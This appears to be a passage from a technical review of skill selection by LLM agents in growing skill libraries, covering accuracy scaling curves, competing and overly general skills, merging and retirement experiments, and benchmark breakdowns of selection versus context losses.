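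*SkillReason* (2026) counts a skill as a substitute only if it can satisfy the core of a request by itself and replace the target without losing an essential capability. A related skill that is broader, narrower or only partly useful doesn't count. The test applies to one request at a time, which makes sense because two skills can be interchangeable for one request but not for another. Similar wording is poor evidence that one skill can replace another. In *CompSkill*, replacing the right guide with another guide to the same database lowered results by 17 to 25 points, while an unrelated document lowered them by 8 to 16.

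### Earlier skills and new ones

Even when two skills differ and better wording can separate them, a rewrite may fix one skill's errors by causing errors for the other. *Skill++* expresses this as a weighted sum for a library that has just gained a skill:

total success = w × success on requests for earlier skills + (1 − w) × success on requests for the new skill.

The weight w is the share of requests that don't need the new skill. Suppose w is 0.9, and the router succeeds on 0.80 of the requests for earlier skills and 0.70 of those for the new one. The overall success rate is 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79. If narrowing the new skill's description raises success on earlier skills to 0.86 and lowers success on the new skill to 0.50, the overall rate becomes 0.774 + 0.05 = 0.824. The library does better overall, but the router now fails on half the requests that need the new skill.

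The result depends heavily on w. If more than about 23% of requests needed the new skill, the same rewrite would lower the total. In a large library w is usually close to 1, so losing one new skill barely changes the total. *Skill++* aims to maximise the average total over a series of additions, which gives some protection against this. Each new skill counts as an earlier one at the next step, so neglecting many of them eventually lowers the average.

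*Skill++* also allows edits only to the incoming skill. This protects earlier descriptions from unwanted changes but leaves overly broad ones in place. If document-assistant were already installed when invoice-reader arrived, invoice-reader's author could clarify its purpose but couldn't narrow document-assistant's description to exclude invoices.

Rewriting a new skill's description can improve selection for both new and earlier skills. In the *Skill++* trial, new skills ranked first for 56.9% of their own requests after rewriting, up from 51.9% with their original descriptions, and results for earlier skills' requests also improved. This fits Wang and colleagues' model, in which adding missing information can reduce the document error for both skills at once. A trade-off between the skills becomes hard to avoid when a description is already accurate and its author can only make the skill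 more or less prominent.

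## Selection tests on growing libraries

The simplest way to test selection as a library grows is to show a model a list of skills and a request, ask it to name one skill, and repeat the test with longer lists. The test ends once the model chooses, so it is practical to run thousands of trials. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, from January 2026, did this with 5 to 200 skills. The paper had first shown that a team of agents that pass work to one another can often be replaced by a single agent with one skill for each role, which cut token use by 53.7% on average in its trials. Those single agents had only three or four skills each, so the paper then tested how many skills one model can choose among.

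### Two hundred synthetic skills

The 200 skills came from templates covering eight domains, such as mathematics, coding and translation, with five kinds of job per domain and five skills per kind of job. A typical entry was "Calculate Sum: Calculate the sum of the given numbers". The library at each size was a random sample from this pool, and each request matched one skill in the sample. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, had to reply with only a skill's identifier.

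With up to 20 skills, both models were right more than 95% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly beyond 50 skills and reached about 20% at 200. The paper calls this a phase transition, meaning that accuracy holds steady until the library reaches the model's capacity and then drops sharply. It fits the results with the formula

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a very small library, κ is the capacity and γ sets the steepness of the fall. For both models γ was about 1.7, and κ was somewhere between 50 and 100.

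Accuracy falls steeply as the library grows, but without the sudden drop that "phase transition" implies. With α at 1, κ at 90 and γ at 1.7, the curve gives 93% at 20 skills, 73% at 50, 46% at 100 and 20% at 200. The capacity κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and selection already fails on many requests in libraries well below that size. The fitted κ was also no higher for GPT-4o than for the smaller model, although the paper's practical advice to builders is that stronger models have a higher capacity.

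The way the test drew its skills probably explains part of the fall. In a random draw of 20 skills from the pool, each skill has on average 0.4 others for the same kind of job, while in the full pool of 200 it has four. A router that always identified the right kind of job and then guessed among its five skills would score 20%, about what the models scored on the full pool. This may be a coincidence, but larger libraries in the test did contain more skills similar to each one.

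### Similar skills at a constant size

A second experiment in the same paper separated the two. For each base skill, such as calculate_sum ("Add all numbers together"), it generated zero, one or two competitors. A competitor had a similar description but did something else, like compute_average ("Compute the mean of all values"). Each request needed the base skill's operation, so choosing a competitor would give a wrong answer.

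With 20 skills and no competitors, accuracy was 100%. Adding one competitor per skill lowered it by 7 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of base skills, and adding two lowered it by 17 to 63 points. Because these additions also made the library larger, the cleanest comparison is between 20 unique skills and ten competing pairs, where accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points.

GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini. With ten base skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o mini scored 37%. Guessing within each group of three would give 33%. Even a small model is unlikely to confuse a sum with an average this often when the request names one of them, so some of the generated competitors were probably closer to their base skills than the sum and average example suggests.

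The experiment shows that similarity between skills makes selection worse when library size stays the same. We can't conclude from it that size is harmless, because the libraries without competitors stopped at 20 skills and nobody tested one with 200 distinct skills.

A further test suggests that prompt length is unlikely to be the cause. It added each skill's instructions to the prompt, at about 30, 100 or 300 tokens per skill. For a library of 150 skills, the instructions would total about 4,500 tokens at the shortest length and 45,000 at the longest. The accuracy curves for the three lengths largely overlapped, though the paper acknowledges that its instructions may have been too simple to challenge the models.

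*Mem2ActBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents use long-term memory, found the same contrast between size and similarity with tools. The researchers offered a model the correct tool alone, then with one or four others:

| Tools offered | Others chosen at random | Others chosen for similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.75% |

Adding the first similar rival caused most of the harm. The model failed on 5.5% of requests even when it had only one tool to choose from, so those errors can't be due to hijacking. Even when the model picked the correct tool, its score for filling in the parameters fell from 29.9 with no rivals to 22.6 with four similar ones.

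As an ordinary library grows, its tools tend to become more similar. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), on agents that build their own libraries of scientific tools, attributes this to crowding in the embedding space. As more tools are added, each tool's nearest neighbour gets closer. For example, if two thermodynamic calculators make slightly different assumptions about their inputs, either could push the other out of the search results. The paper offers this explanation without measuring the effect, but it would explain why large libraries do badly even if the number of tools is not itself the problem.

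But unrelated skills aren't entirely harmless. Liu and colleagues ran agents on ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, and the agents loaded only 18.6% of the skills they needed. When the researchers replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of roughly the same length, the share rose to 63.9%. Replacing only the descriptions raised it almost as much in a single run. So the length of the list was again not the main problem. Few of the irrelevant skills were plausible alternatives to the right ones, so meaningful text can apparently keep an agent from loading the right skill even without competing closely with it.

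### Choosing a group first

If a model often chooses wrongly from a long list, a builder can split the choice into two stages, so that the model first picks a group of skills and then one skill from that group. The January paper tested this with 4 to 40 groups of three skills, or 12 to 120 skills in total. In libraries of 60 or more skills, choosing in two stages raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Sorting by domain worked as well as sorting by similarity, because the two methods produced much the same groups in this library.

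These gains are hard to interpret. The three skills in a group were near-synonyms, like "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and the test accepted only the base skill, so many of the choices it marked wrong would have done a user little harm. The smaller model also overtook the larger one, which is strange. This may reflect a bias in how the models choose from a short menu. For instance, if the base skill came first in each group, a model that favoured the first item would score well without distinguishing the three. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence that grouping prevents harmful hijacking. Grouping also adds a way to fail, because a model that picks the wrong group is never shown the right skill.

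### A logarithmic decline

Chen and colleagues, in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, ran a much larger test, with 15 models, 1,141 real skills and more than 3 million routing or execution decisions. For every model, the accuracy of a single choice fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the library's size:

accuracy = a − b × ln N.

Suppose a model scores 95% with 10 skills and loses 5 points each time the library doubles. It scores 90% with 20 skills, 85% with 40, 80% with 80 and 75% with 160. The first 5-point drop comes after adding 10 skills, and the last comes after adding 80. The slope b is about 7.2 points (5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A model with half that slope that also started at 95% would lose 2.5 points per doubling and score 85% with 160 skills.

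The kind of error changed as the libraries grew. At first, misdirected requests went to closely related skills, such as one contract skill instead of another. Later, they went to skills in other families, so a contract request might go to an email skill. Finally, overly general "black-hole" skills took requests from many parts of the library, as document-assistant did in the office example.

The library's contents could explain part of this sequence, even if the way the model chooses stays the same. If one skill in 100 is overly general, a library of ten has about a 10% chance of including one, whereas a library of 1,000 will have about ten. The model might pick any of those for almost any request, while it would confuse a specialised skill with only a few others. Someone who checks each new skill against similar existing skills could miss this, because a very general skill may not closely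 resemble any of the skills it is chosen over.

Other studies have found the same kinds of error. In the full library that *Skill++* tested, confusion between similar skills, crowding by generic skills and crowding by duplicates made up 70.0% of routing errors under the original descriptions. That share is probably higher than in a library that grew by itself, because the test library was deliberately filled with similar skills. *Skill-Use* found few wrong calls, and they clustered on broad descriptions.

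### Threshold or steady decline

A builder would draw different conclusions from the two curves. If there is a threshold between 50 and 100 skills, a library of 40 is reasonably safe and cutting it to 20 gains little accuracy. If accuracy instead follows the logarithmic law, cutting 40 skills to 20 gains as much as cutting 400 to 200.

Both papers report that their curves fit with an R² above 0.97. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Such a high value sounds decisive, but it does little to separate these two shapes. Across the library sizes from 20 to 200 that the January paper used, a logarithmic line fits that paper's own S-shaped curve with an R² of about 0.98. The shapes differ mainly in very small libraries, where the S-curve is nearly flat, and in very large ones:

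| Skills | S-shaped curve, with κ at 90 | Logarithmic example, losing 5 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 95% |
| 50 | 73% | 83% |
| 200 | 20% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 62% |

A capacity of 50 to 100 skills is not a general limit on what models can choose from. Liu and colleagues asked three models to choose up to five skills for each task from the complete list. On average, the models found 98.4% of the needed skills when the list contained no irrelevant ones, 91.5% when it contained 10, 88.7% with 100 and 73.9% with 1,000.

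These figures don't follow a logarithmic line closely either. Going from 10 irrelevant skills to 100 lowered scores by 2.8 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowered them by 14.8. But the measure was different, since many tasks needed several skills and the models got credit for each one they found. If more of the added skills had closely resembled the needed ones, the models would presumably have done worse at every library size.

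Accuracy keeps falling as libraries grow far beyond the supposed threshold. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on libraries of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tools. Between the first two sizes, the F1 score of ordinary retrieval fell from 0.496 to 0.415, while that of a method that works over several turns fell less, from 0.573 to 0.520. Every method compared scored lower still at 16,000 tools.

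Li's survey of skill research, which covers work up to the end of May 2026, rates the evidence for a drop in accuracy at roughly 100 skills as moderate. The only controlled sweep of library sizes it includes is from the January paper. According to the survey, where accuracy drops depends on retriever quality, description length, how distinct the skills are and whether the router can read their full text. A threshold measured on one library is therefore a poor guide to another.

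The logarithmic law has better evidence because it comes from 15 models and real skills, while the other curve comes from two old models and a set of templates. Both curves use only the library's size, so each would predict the same score for any two libraries of 20 skills. In the test with competing pairs, however, two libraries of that size differed by 18 to 30 points. The January paper proposes another term that subtracts accuracy for similarity, but its fitted curve omits that term. For deciding whether to install another skill, its similarity to the skills already installed probably matters more than whether it is the 40th or the 60th.

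### An optimised library

Chen and colleagues then used their laws to improve a library, and measured the effect on routing decisions they had held out and on two benchmarks of whole tasks:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out routing accuracy | 71.3% | 91.7% |
| Hijacking | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Mean pass rate on ClawBench | 49.3% | 61.6% |
| Mean pass rate on ClawMark | 28.4% | 34.5% |

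Routing errors fell from 28.7% of decisions to 8.3%, a drop of about 70%. If the hijacking figures are also shares of all decisions, hijacking made up 78% of the errors before the optimisation and 49% afterwards, and the fall in hijacking accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

These results, including the fall in hijacking from 22.4% to 4.1%, come from the optimisation as a whole, so someone who only rewrites descriptions should not expect the same drop. According to the abstract, agents' performance depends partly on a library's structure, its granularity (how broad each skill is) and its exposure policy (which skills the model sees), and a builder could change all three at once. Boundary rewriting, removing overly general skills and auditing near neighbours are all plausible ways to get such a gain, but the published totals don't separate their effects.

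The harm from removing a black-hole skill is just as hard to work out. Requests meant for other skills would no longer go to it, but some users may have relied on it for work that no other skill in the library does. A test would reveal their loss only if it still included requests meant for the removed skill.

The gains in completed tasks were smaller, at 12.3 points on ClawBench and 6.1 on ClawMark. ClawMark has 100 tasks in which an agent works with email, calendars and spreadsheets over several simulated days, while new messages arrive and files change. An agent can fail such a task for many reasons besides choosing the wrong skill.

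Chen and colleagues found that when a task needs several skills and the model chooses them all before running any, the chance of getting every choice right is roughly the product of the separate chances. Three choices would all be right about 36% of the time if each had an accuracy of 71.3%, and about 77% of the time at 91.7%. But once the agent has carried out a step correctly and can see the result, its difficult later choices improve by a factor of about four. A finished spreadsheet, for example, may make it obvious that the next step is to export a report. The slope b from the routing tests also predicted how much different models benefited. A test that requires every choice in advance will therefore tend to understate how well an agent selects skills as it works.

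### Choosing a skill and loading it

Selection tests can also be too optimistic, because agents often fail to load skills that they can recognise. Liu and colleagues' results for individual models, with 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, give the share of needed skills that each model found in the two situations:

| Model | Named when only choosing | Loaded while working |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 82.5% | 20.9% |
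| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 40.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 21.5% |

GLM-5 was the best of the three models at choosing skills but, by a small margin, the worst at loading them, so anyone who used the selection test to pick a model for an agent would have picked the wrong one. When the researchers told agents to consider which skills to use before starting work, the share of needed skills loaded on the ten-task subset rose from 18.6% to 44.6%, still short of the 73.5% that agents loaded with no irrelevant skills installed. A clearer description may not help much when the model already recognises a skill but doesn't load it.

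A selection test also doesn't measure how much a wrong choice matters. Song and Wei found that agents' pass rates fell by up to 21% when a small set of helpful skills grew into a library of 202. A test that stops once the model names a skill can count how often the model chose a rival, but evaluators have to run the task to learn whether the rival's instructions made it fail or worked just as well.

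## Experiments that add, resize or retire overlapping skills

Chen and colleagues made too many changes at once in their optimised library to show which one reduced hijacking. Other experiments test one planned change to a library, such as adding a second skill for the same job, by running the same requests before and after it.

### Adding a second skill for the same job

Adding skills to a library can make a router fail on requests it used to handle correctly. In *Skill++*, the router chose correctly for 115 requests when the skills they needed were first added. Once the library had grown to 731 skills, it failed on 62 of those requests, although neither the router nor the needed skills had changed. Hundreds of skills were added in between, so this result doesn't show the effect of a single competing skill.

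One of Kang's *SkillSeam* experiments tests the effect of a single rival skill. An agent running GLM-5.3-Flash started with one expense skill and one unrelated skill. Kang then replaced the unrelated skill with a second expense skill that used synonyms and was exactly the same length, leaving the original expense skill unchanged. The 32 requests came in 16 pairs, each asking for the same operation in two wordings.

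With the unrelated skill installed, all 32 requests went to the original expense skill. With the synonymous skill installed, 15 of the 32 went to the synonymous skill. In 8 of the 16 pairs, the two wordings went to different skills. The effect appeared for every kind of request, from 2 of 8 requests to add up expenses to 6 of 8 requests to set a budget. Kang held the number of skills and the length of the text constant, so neither can explain the effect.

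But both skills could do the work, so a request that moved from one to the other did not necessarily leave the user worse off. When Kang added a synonymous skill to a library of 16 and ran 32 ordinary tasks, accuracy didn't change. An earlier version of the paired test, with 30 runs per condition, had also produced no competition between the chosen skills, and Kang redesigned it to be more sensitive.

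*One Skill Too Many* tested 312 pairs of public skills that do the same job. Its researchers installed one skill from each pair in the coding agent Claude Code and gave three Claude models a task that called for it, then repeated the task with the second skill installed as well. The share of runs that used the first skill fell by 19.9 percentage points. Adding an unrelated skill instead lowered it by 5.9 points, so about 14 points of the fall came from the second skill doing the same job as the first.

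With a second skill installed, the agents completed just as many tasks as before but followed fewer of the original skill's specific instructions, such as using a set format or not committing changes. With only the original skill installed, they met 57.3% of its main requirements. Adding the other skill lowered this by 2.6 points, or by 5.6 points for requirements that the added skill didn't share. These averages include the many runs in which the agent still used the original skill. Among runs with the same pair of skills and the same model, those that opened the added skill first scored 9.4 points lower on the unshared requirements than those that opened the original first.

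The researchers also raised Claude Code's limit on the total length of its skill list. Under the usual limit, 95.8% of the lists shown to the model Opus 5 would have lost at least one of the two descriptions. Rewriting a description can't help if the model never sees it. Descriptions may therefore have less influence in ordinary use than they did in the experiment.

### Two skills that claim the same operation

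Kang also tested what happens when the texts of two skills overlap. In the clear version, one skill exported reports and the other converted currencies. In the altered version, each skill's text said that it did both jobs. In audits for ownership conflicts, the agent reported a conflict in none of the 16 audits of the clear version and in 14 of the 16 audits of the altered version. It also opened the wrong skill first in 8 audits of the altered version and in none of the clear version.

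Kang planted the overlap in all 16 altered audits. The audits detected it in 14 and raised no false alarms on the clear version, which is a good result for a check that takes little effort. This result measures how well an audit detects overlap, not how often requests go to the wrong skill.

Kang ran 32 ordinary tasks without asking about conflicts, and the number that went to the wrong skill rose from 0 to 3. If the overlap had no effect, three changed tasks would still all change in the same direction a quarter of the time (exact McNemar test). With so few tasks, the true rate of wrong selections could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. As with the synonymous skills, the skill counted as wrong may have done the job just as well.

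### Vague triggers and "not for" labels

Conflicts in Kang's experiment rose from 3 to 30 of 32 tasks when bland labels replaced triggers that the agent could check against the user's request with a yes or no. A label like "helps with scheduling" leaves the agent to guess where the skill's job ends. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points, which is one task. The agents loaded far more skill text than before, so in many runs they were probably opening several skills and still finding what they needed.

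This is good evidence that the wording of descriptions affects routing. But Kang damaged clear descriptions instead of repairing vague ones. The resulting loss in routing performance is roughly the most that a rewrite could recover in that library, and rewriting a description that is already fairly clear should recover much less.

Adding exclusion clauses can also reduce accuracy. In a separate test on an unorganised 16-skill library, Kang added prose labels saying what each skill was "not for", and accuracy fell from 0.910 to 0.857. Kang's explanation is that such labels describe a boundary without making the trigger any easier to observe. For example, "not for invoices" is easy to apply when the user mentions an invoice, but harder when the user asks for "the amounts out of this PDF", because the model must first work out that the PDF is an invoice.

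The explanation is plausible, but accuracy alone can't confirm it, and Kang's paper doesn't report whether the labels changed which skills the agent opened. With so few tasks, the drop from 91 correct out of 100 to 84 out of 98 could also easily be chance. *Skill++* had a model write each exclusion clause against specific similar skills, and found that the clauses helped selection. I would treat Kang's result only as a reason to test exclusion clauses before relying on them.

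The bland labels were the fifth of six changes that Kang made one on top of another, so the library already had a synonymous skill, a missing boundary and a broken reference. The labels might do less harm in a library without the earlier changes. The series also used only one model and one random seed, and Kang, the sole author, was testing principles from a guide that Kang's own studio publishes.

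### Merging and splitting

For the last change in the series, Kang merged one small skill into a larger one and split another into parts with blurred boundaries. Accuracy fell by 12.5 points, from 29 correct tasks out of 32 to 25, the largest drop in the series. Either the merge or the split could be responsible, because Kang made them together. Even if only four tasks changed, all from correct to incorrect, chance alone would make four changes go the same way one time in eight. Kang also chose both changes as examples of bad sizing, so the result is little evidence of whether a sensible merge would help.

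In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) tested merging as a repair. They wrote 16 pairs of skills for the same job, each with six rules that a program could check. In one pair, both skills covered commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change. One required the note to start with a word like "feat:" and the other with a ticket number, so no note could satisfy both, but most of the other rules were compatible. The researchers gave the model both files, so selection could not cause errors.

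Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was loaded alone, but 61% to 62% of each skill's rules when both were loaded. In most outputs, the model followed all the rules unique to one skill and none of those unique to the other. A better router couldn't prevent this, because it happens after both skills have loaded.

Merging the two files did prevent it. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the merged file, all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the compatible rules, but models that wrote their own merged files followed 71% to 95%. Weaker models often misjudged which rules interacted. A worked example in the merged file helped only if it obeyed the rules of both skills.

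A maintainer who merges two overlapping skills should therefore check that the new file keeps what users valued in each. The merged skill also needs a description that covers both jobs, and this broader description could lead the model to pick it for requests that should go to a third skill. Razmara and colleagues didn't test this risk.

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that cleans up a skill library before an agent uses it, partly by merging skills whose bodies are identical. In one test with 500 skills, an agent with a word-matching search processed 5.56% more text after the cleanup. The researchers think the search was favouring the longer descriptions of merged skills, but they didn't check whether the agent also chose those skills for requests meant for others.

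*SkillFlow* (2026) found that agents did best when they kept revising one or a few reusable skills instead of writing a new one for each variation of a task. This favours larger skills, but the agents organised their own libraries, and a stronger model may both write better skills and keep fewer of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that merging skills caused the better results.

### Retiring skills

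*SkillOps* also retires skills, but only those that are rarely used and have a duplicate in the library. This rule makes it unlikely that users lose a capability, but it would not address most hijacking. A black-hole skill would never qualify because it is heavily used, since it receives requests meant for other skills. When two skills have identical bodies, the system likewise keeps the one with the better record of use.

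Song and colleagues tested the cleaned library with seven kinds of agent on 185 simulated household tasks. Success rose by 0 to 2.9 points, but merging and retirement account for only part of this, because the clean-up also repaired skills and added checks. In a separate test with the researchers' own agent, success fell from 79.5% to 71.9% without merging and to 73.2% without retirement. These drops are larger than the gains in the first test, but it isn't clear what the two rules had removed, since both need duplicates to act on and the library for that test held 200 real skills and no listed duplicates.

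Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, studied retirement in a library that an agent writes for itself. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted hard programming tasks over 100 rounds, wrote new skills from its failures, and chose one skill or none for each task. Each skill had a score:

score = (successes − failures) / number of uses.

The system retired a skill after at least 100 uses if its score was −0.10 or lower, which means no more than 45 successes in 100. It also kept at most 50 skills active and dropped the lowest scorer to make room for a new one. The researchers then altered one part of the system at a time:

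| Version | Change in pass rate | Tasks given a skill | Skills active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | +32.8 points | 73% | 50 |
| No skill ever shown to the model | +0.2 | 0% | 42 |
| Harsher retirement | −1.9 | 19% | 2 |
| Limit raised to 100 skills | +31.7 | 75% | 100 |
| Similar failure labels no longer combined | +37.4 | 80% | 50 |
| New skills allowed where an existing one applies | +36.3 | 70% | 50 |

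Under the harsher retirement rules, a skill was dropped after 20 uses if it had failed at least as often as it had succeeded. Twenty uses are too few to tell a bad skill from an unlucky one, and the library shrank to two skills. Zhang and colleagues call this active harm because the pass rate ended slightly lower than it began, but the drop amounts to less than one of the 40 test tasks. It matters more that the harsher rules lost the improvement of about 33 points that the standard rules achieved.

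The table gives little evidence that smaller libraries work better. Doubling the limit to 100 skills left the average gain almost unchanged, although results varied more between runs. Turning off either safeguard against duplicates did no harm, but the researchers expect duplicates to matter more in larger and more varied libraries. Retiring skills too readily did do harm, but the researchers never ran a version without retirement, so their claim that it is essential is untested.

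The score doesn't compare results with a skill to results without it. The pass rate at the start was about 26%, but a skill that raised it to 40% on the tasks it served would score −0.20, and the system would retire it. An overly general skill that took easy requests from its neighbours would score well, because the agent would complete most of them anyway. The longer paper, *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that its rule measures correlation and not causation. The system keeps retired skills and their records, so a maintainer could restore one that was retired by mistake.

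Comparing results with and without a skill avoids that weakness but introduces another. Equal results could mean that the model no longer needs the skill, or that it fails the task either way. *Beyond Gain* (2026) proves that a score cannot separate these cases if it is always zero when the two results are equal. It recommends retiring a skill only when there is evidence that the model can do the work without it. Mistakes affect people the maintainer never sees, because a public library serves users whose tasks are not in any test.

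Other systems remove skills for reasons that have little to do with overlap. In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most removals happened because the library was full, and few were for proven harm. In *Selm* (2026), adding five skills to a library of five left accuracy on spreadsheet tasks at 17.5%. The next round added two more skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Either the additions or the markdowns could have caused the rise.

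All of these retirement studies measured task success. None counted how many requests went to the wrong skill before and after a removal, and none retired a skill because it was capturing requests. The case for removing black-hole skills therefore rests mostly on the reasonable expectation that a removed skill can't capture anything. It remains untested how many of its requests would then go to the right skill, to another wrong one, or to none.

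### From an audit to a fix

An audit can find that two skills overlap, but it takes separate tests to show whether ordinary requests go to the wrong one and, if they do, whether a particular fix helps.

*One Skill Too Many* reconstructed the skills installed in public software projects and estimated that 23.5% of them were installed alongside another skill that does the same job. In projects that had copied a whole collection of skills, the figure was 37%. Similar descriptions were a poor guide to which skills overlapped. A model read both bodies in candidate pairs from different projects, and at each similarity level below 0.9 it judged that only 10% to 37% of the pairs did the same job.

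The remaining pairs, which an audit for duplicates would treat as false alarms, may matter more for hijacking, because a request that goes to a similar-sounding skill for a different job is likely to go badly. They are also the pairs that boundary rewriting could help, since their descriptions can state a real difference.

To find out whether a flagged pair of skills causes problems, a maintainer has to run ordinary requests for both and check which skill the model selects. Running the same requests again after a change shows whether the change helped, and whether the model stopped selecting either skill for requests it should handle.

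*One Skill Too Many* tests a fix that leaves the descriptions alone. When the agent first opens the rival skill, a small program blocks it and tells the agent to use the installed one. The timing is good, because in 97% of the runs that opened the rival first, the agent hadn't yet changed any files. The agents switched to the installed skill in 96% of cases, and then met its particular requirements about as often as in runs that had opened it first. But every request in the experiment was meant for the installed skill, so the test couldn't detect the harm that the block would do to someone who wanted the rival.

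## Runs of whole tasks by agents

Experiments that block one skill or plant a duplicate show how two particular skills interact, but not how much of the damage in a large library comes from hijacking. To find out, several teams have given agents complete tasks with many skills installed, and recorded which skills the agents opened and whether their work passed.

Most of these teams took their tasks from *SkillsBench* (2026), a collection of nearly 90 tasks in areas such as finance, data analysis and document processing. Each task comes with files to work on, a program that checks the result, and one or more skills meant to help. Opening the intended skill can make an agent do worse. On the exam-block-sequencing task, agents passed 7.4 percentage points less often with the skill than without it, and the benchmark's audit suggests that a generic recipe can displace a better approach the agent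 would have found itself.

### Splitting the loss in two

Song and Wei kept only the tasks where each intended skill, tested alone, raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. This left 38 task-model pairs, 21 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents first worked with only the helpful skills installed, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills, for 2,545 runs in all. The largest library pooled the skills for every task in the benchmark, so nobody had designed the added skills to compete with the helpful ones.

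With 202 skills, the pass rate was 21 percentage points lower than the starting level of about 47%. The agents therefore lost more than two-fifths of their successes. They might have opened the right skills less often, or they might have done worse work even with the right skills, because of the longer list in their context. To separate these causes, Song and Wei sorted the runs into three groups:

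- H: the agent opened only helpful skills.
- W: the agent opened at least one other skill, with or without a helpful one.
- N: the agent opened no skill.

Let H, W and N also stand for each group's share of the runs in the large library, and h, w and n for the groups' pass rates. The overall pass rate is then Hh + Ww + Nn. With only helpful skills installed, group W is empty, and the pass rate is H₀h₀ + N₀n₀, where the zero marks values from that small library. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the loss. Adding and subtracting H₀h + N₀n then splits the loss exactly into two parts:

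context part = H₀(h₀ − h) + N₀(n₀ − n)

selection part = (H₀ − H)h + (N₀ − N)n − Ww

The context part holds the groups' shares at their original values and counts only the fall in pass rates within each group. The selection part holds the pass rates at their values in the large library and counts only the movement of runs between groups. The results, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

| Skills in library | Total loss | Selection part | Context part |
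|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.22) |
| 102 | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.23) |
| 202 | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.27) | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) | 0.07 (−0.13 to 0.25) |

Song and Wei conclude that selection is the main bottleneck, because the interval for the selection effect excludes zero in the two larger libraries, while the interval for the context effect includes zero in every library. But the context intervals are so wide that the context effect could be larger than the selection effect.

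Pooling the two models also makes selection look more important than it was on average across them. Sonnet passes more often than Haiku, and its share of the runs in group H rose from about 48% to 69% as Haiku stopped opening skills. This kept the group's pass rate higher and hid some of the fall within each model. Calculated separately, the context part at 202 skills was 0.09 for Haiku and 0.11 for Sonnet, and the selection part was 0.17 for Haiku and 0.04 for Sonnet. Weighting these by the number of pairs gives about 0.10 for context and 0.11 for selection.

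### How much of the selection part is hijacking

The selection part also includes runs in which the agent opened no skill, which aren't hijackings. Between the smallest and largest libraries, 35.4% of all runs left group H, with 26.5 points going to group N and 8.9 to group W.

The pass rates give a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from each move. In the 202-skill library, runs in group H passed 45% of the time, compared with 7% for group N and about 9% for group W. The extra runs without a skill therefore account for about 0.265 × 0.38, or 0.10, of the loss. Runs with a wrong skill account for about 0.089 × 0.36, or 0.03, so by this estimate hijacking accounts for about a seventh of the total loss of 0.21. The estimate assumes that the runs in each group would otherwise have done equally well, which may be false if agents choose wrong skills mainly on hard tasks.

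The same calculation gives very different results for the two models:

| With 202 skills | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no skill, small library to large | 19.1% to 65.9% | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| Runs with a wrong skill | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| Total loss | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Loss from context | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Loss from opening no skill | about 0.15 | about 0 |
| Loss from opening a wrong skill | about 0.02 | about 0.05 |

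Hijacking accounts for less than a tenth of Haiku's loss but about a third of Sonnet's. The few Sonnet runs that opened no skill passed 80% of the time, so Sonnet may have skipped skills mainly when it didn't need them. Both shares are imprecise, and Sonnet's loss is based on only 17 tasks.

Wrong choices were also concentrated in a few tasks. In mario-coin-counting, where agents chose video-frame-extraction in all 26 runs, the helpful skills covered video conversion, image editing and counting objects. The 202-skill library averaged 13 runs for each task and model, so the 26 may be all the runs of that task by both models. If so, one description would account for more than half of the roughly 44 runs with a wrong skill. In another task, finding the causes of anomalies in a trend, agents often opened senior-data-scientist before four narrower skills for jobs such as cleaning data and causal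 analysis. Someone trying to reduce capture in this library could start with those two descriptions.

However, Song and Wei's list of the most frequent wrong choices at 202 skills adds up to 109 runs, while their table of shares implies only about 44 runs with any wrong skill. The list may combine several library sizes. If all 109 runs came from the largest library, hijacking would explain much more than a seventh of the loss.

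### Agents that open nothing

*Lost in Implicit Routing* attributes nearly all the trouble to agents opening too few skills. Liu, Chen and Zhang ran three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, three times on each of 82 *SkillsBench* tasks. They added irrelevant skills sampled at random from a public marketplace.

| Skills added | Needed skills loaded | Runs with no skill | Runs with a wrong skill | Success within three attempts |
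|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 0% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 0.3% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 1.8% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 7.2% | 38.6% |

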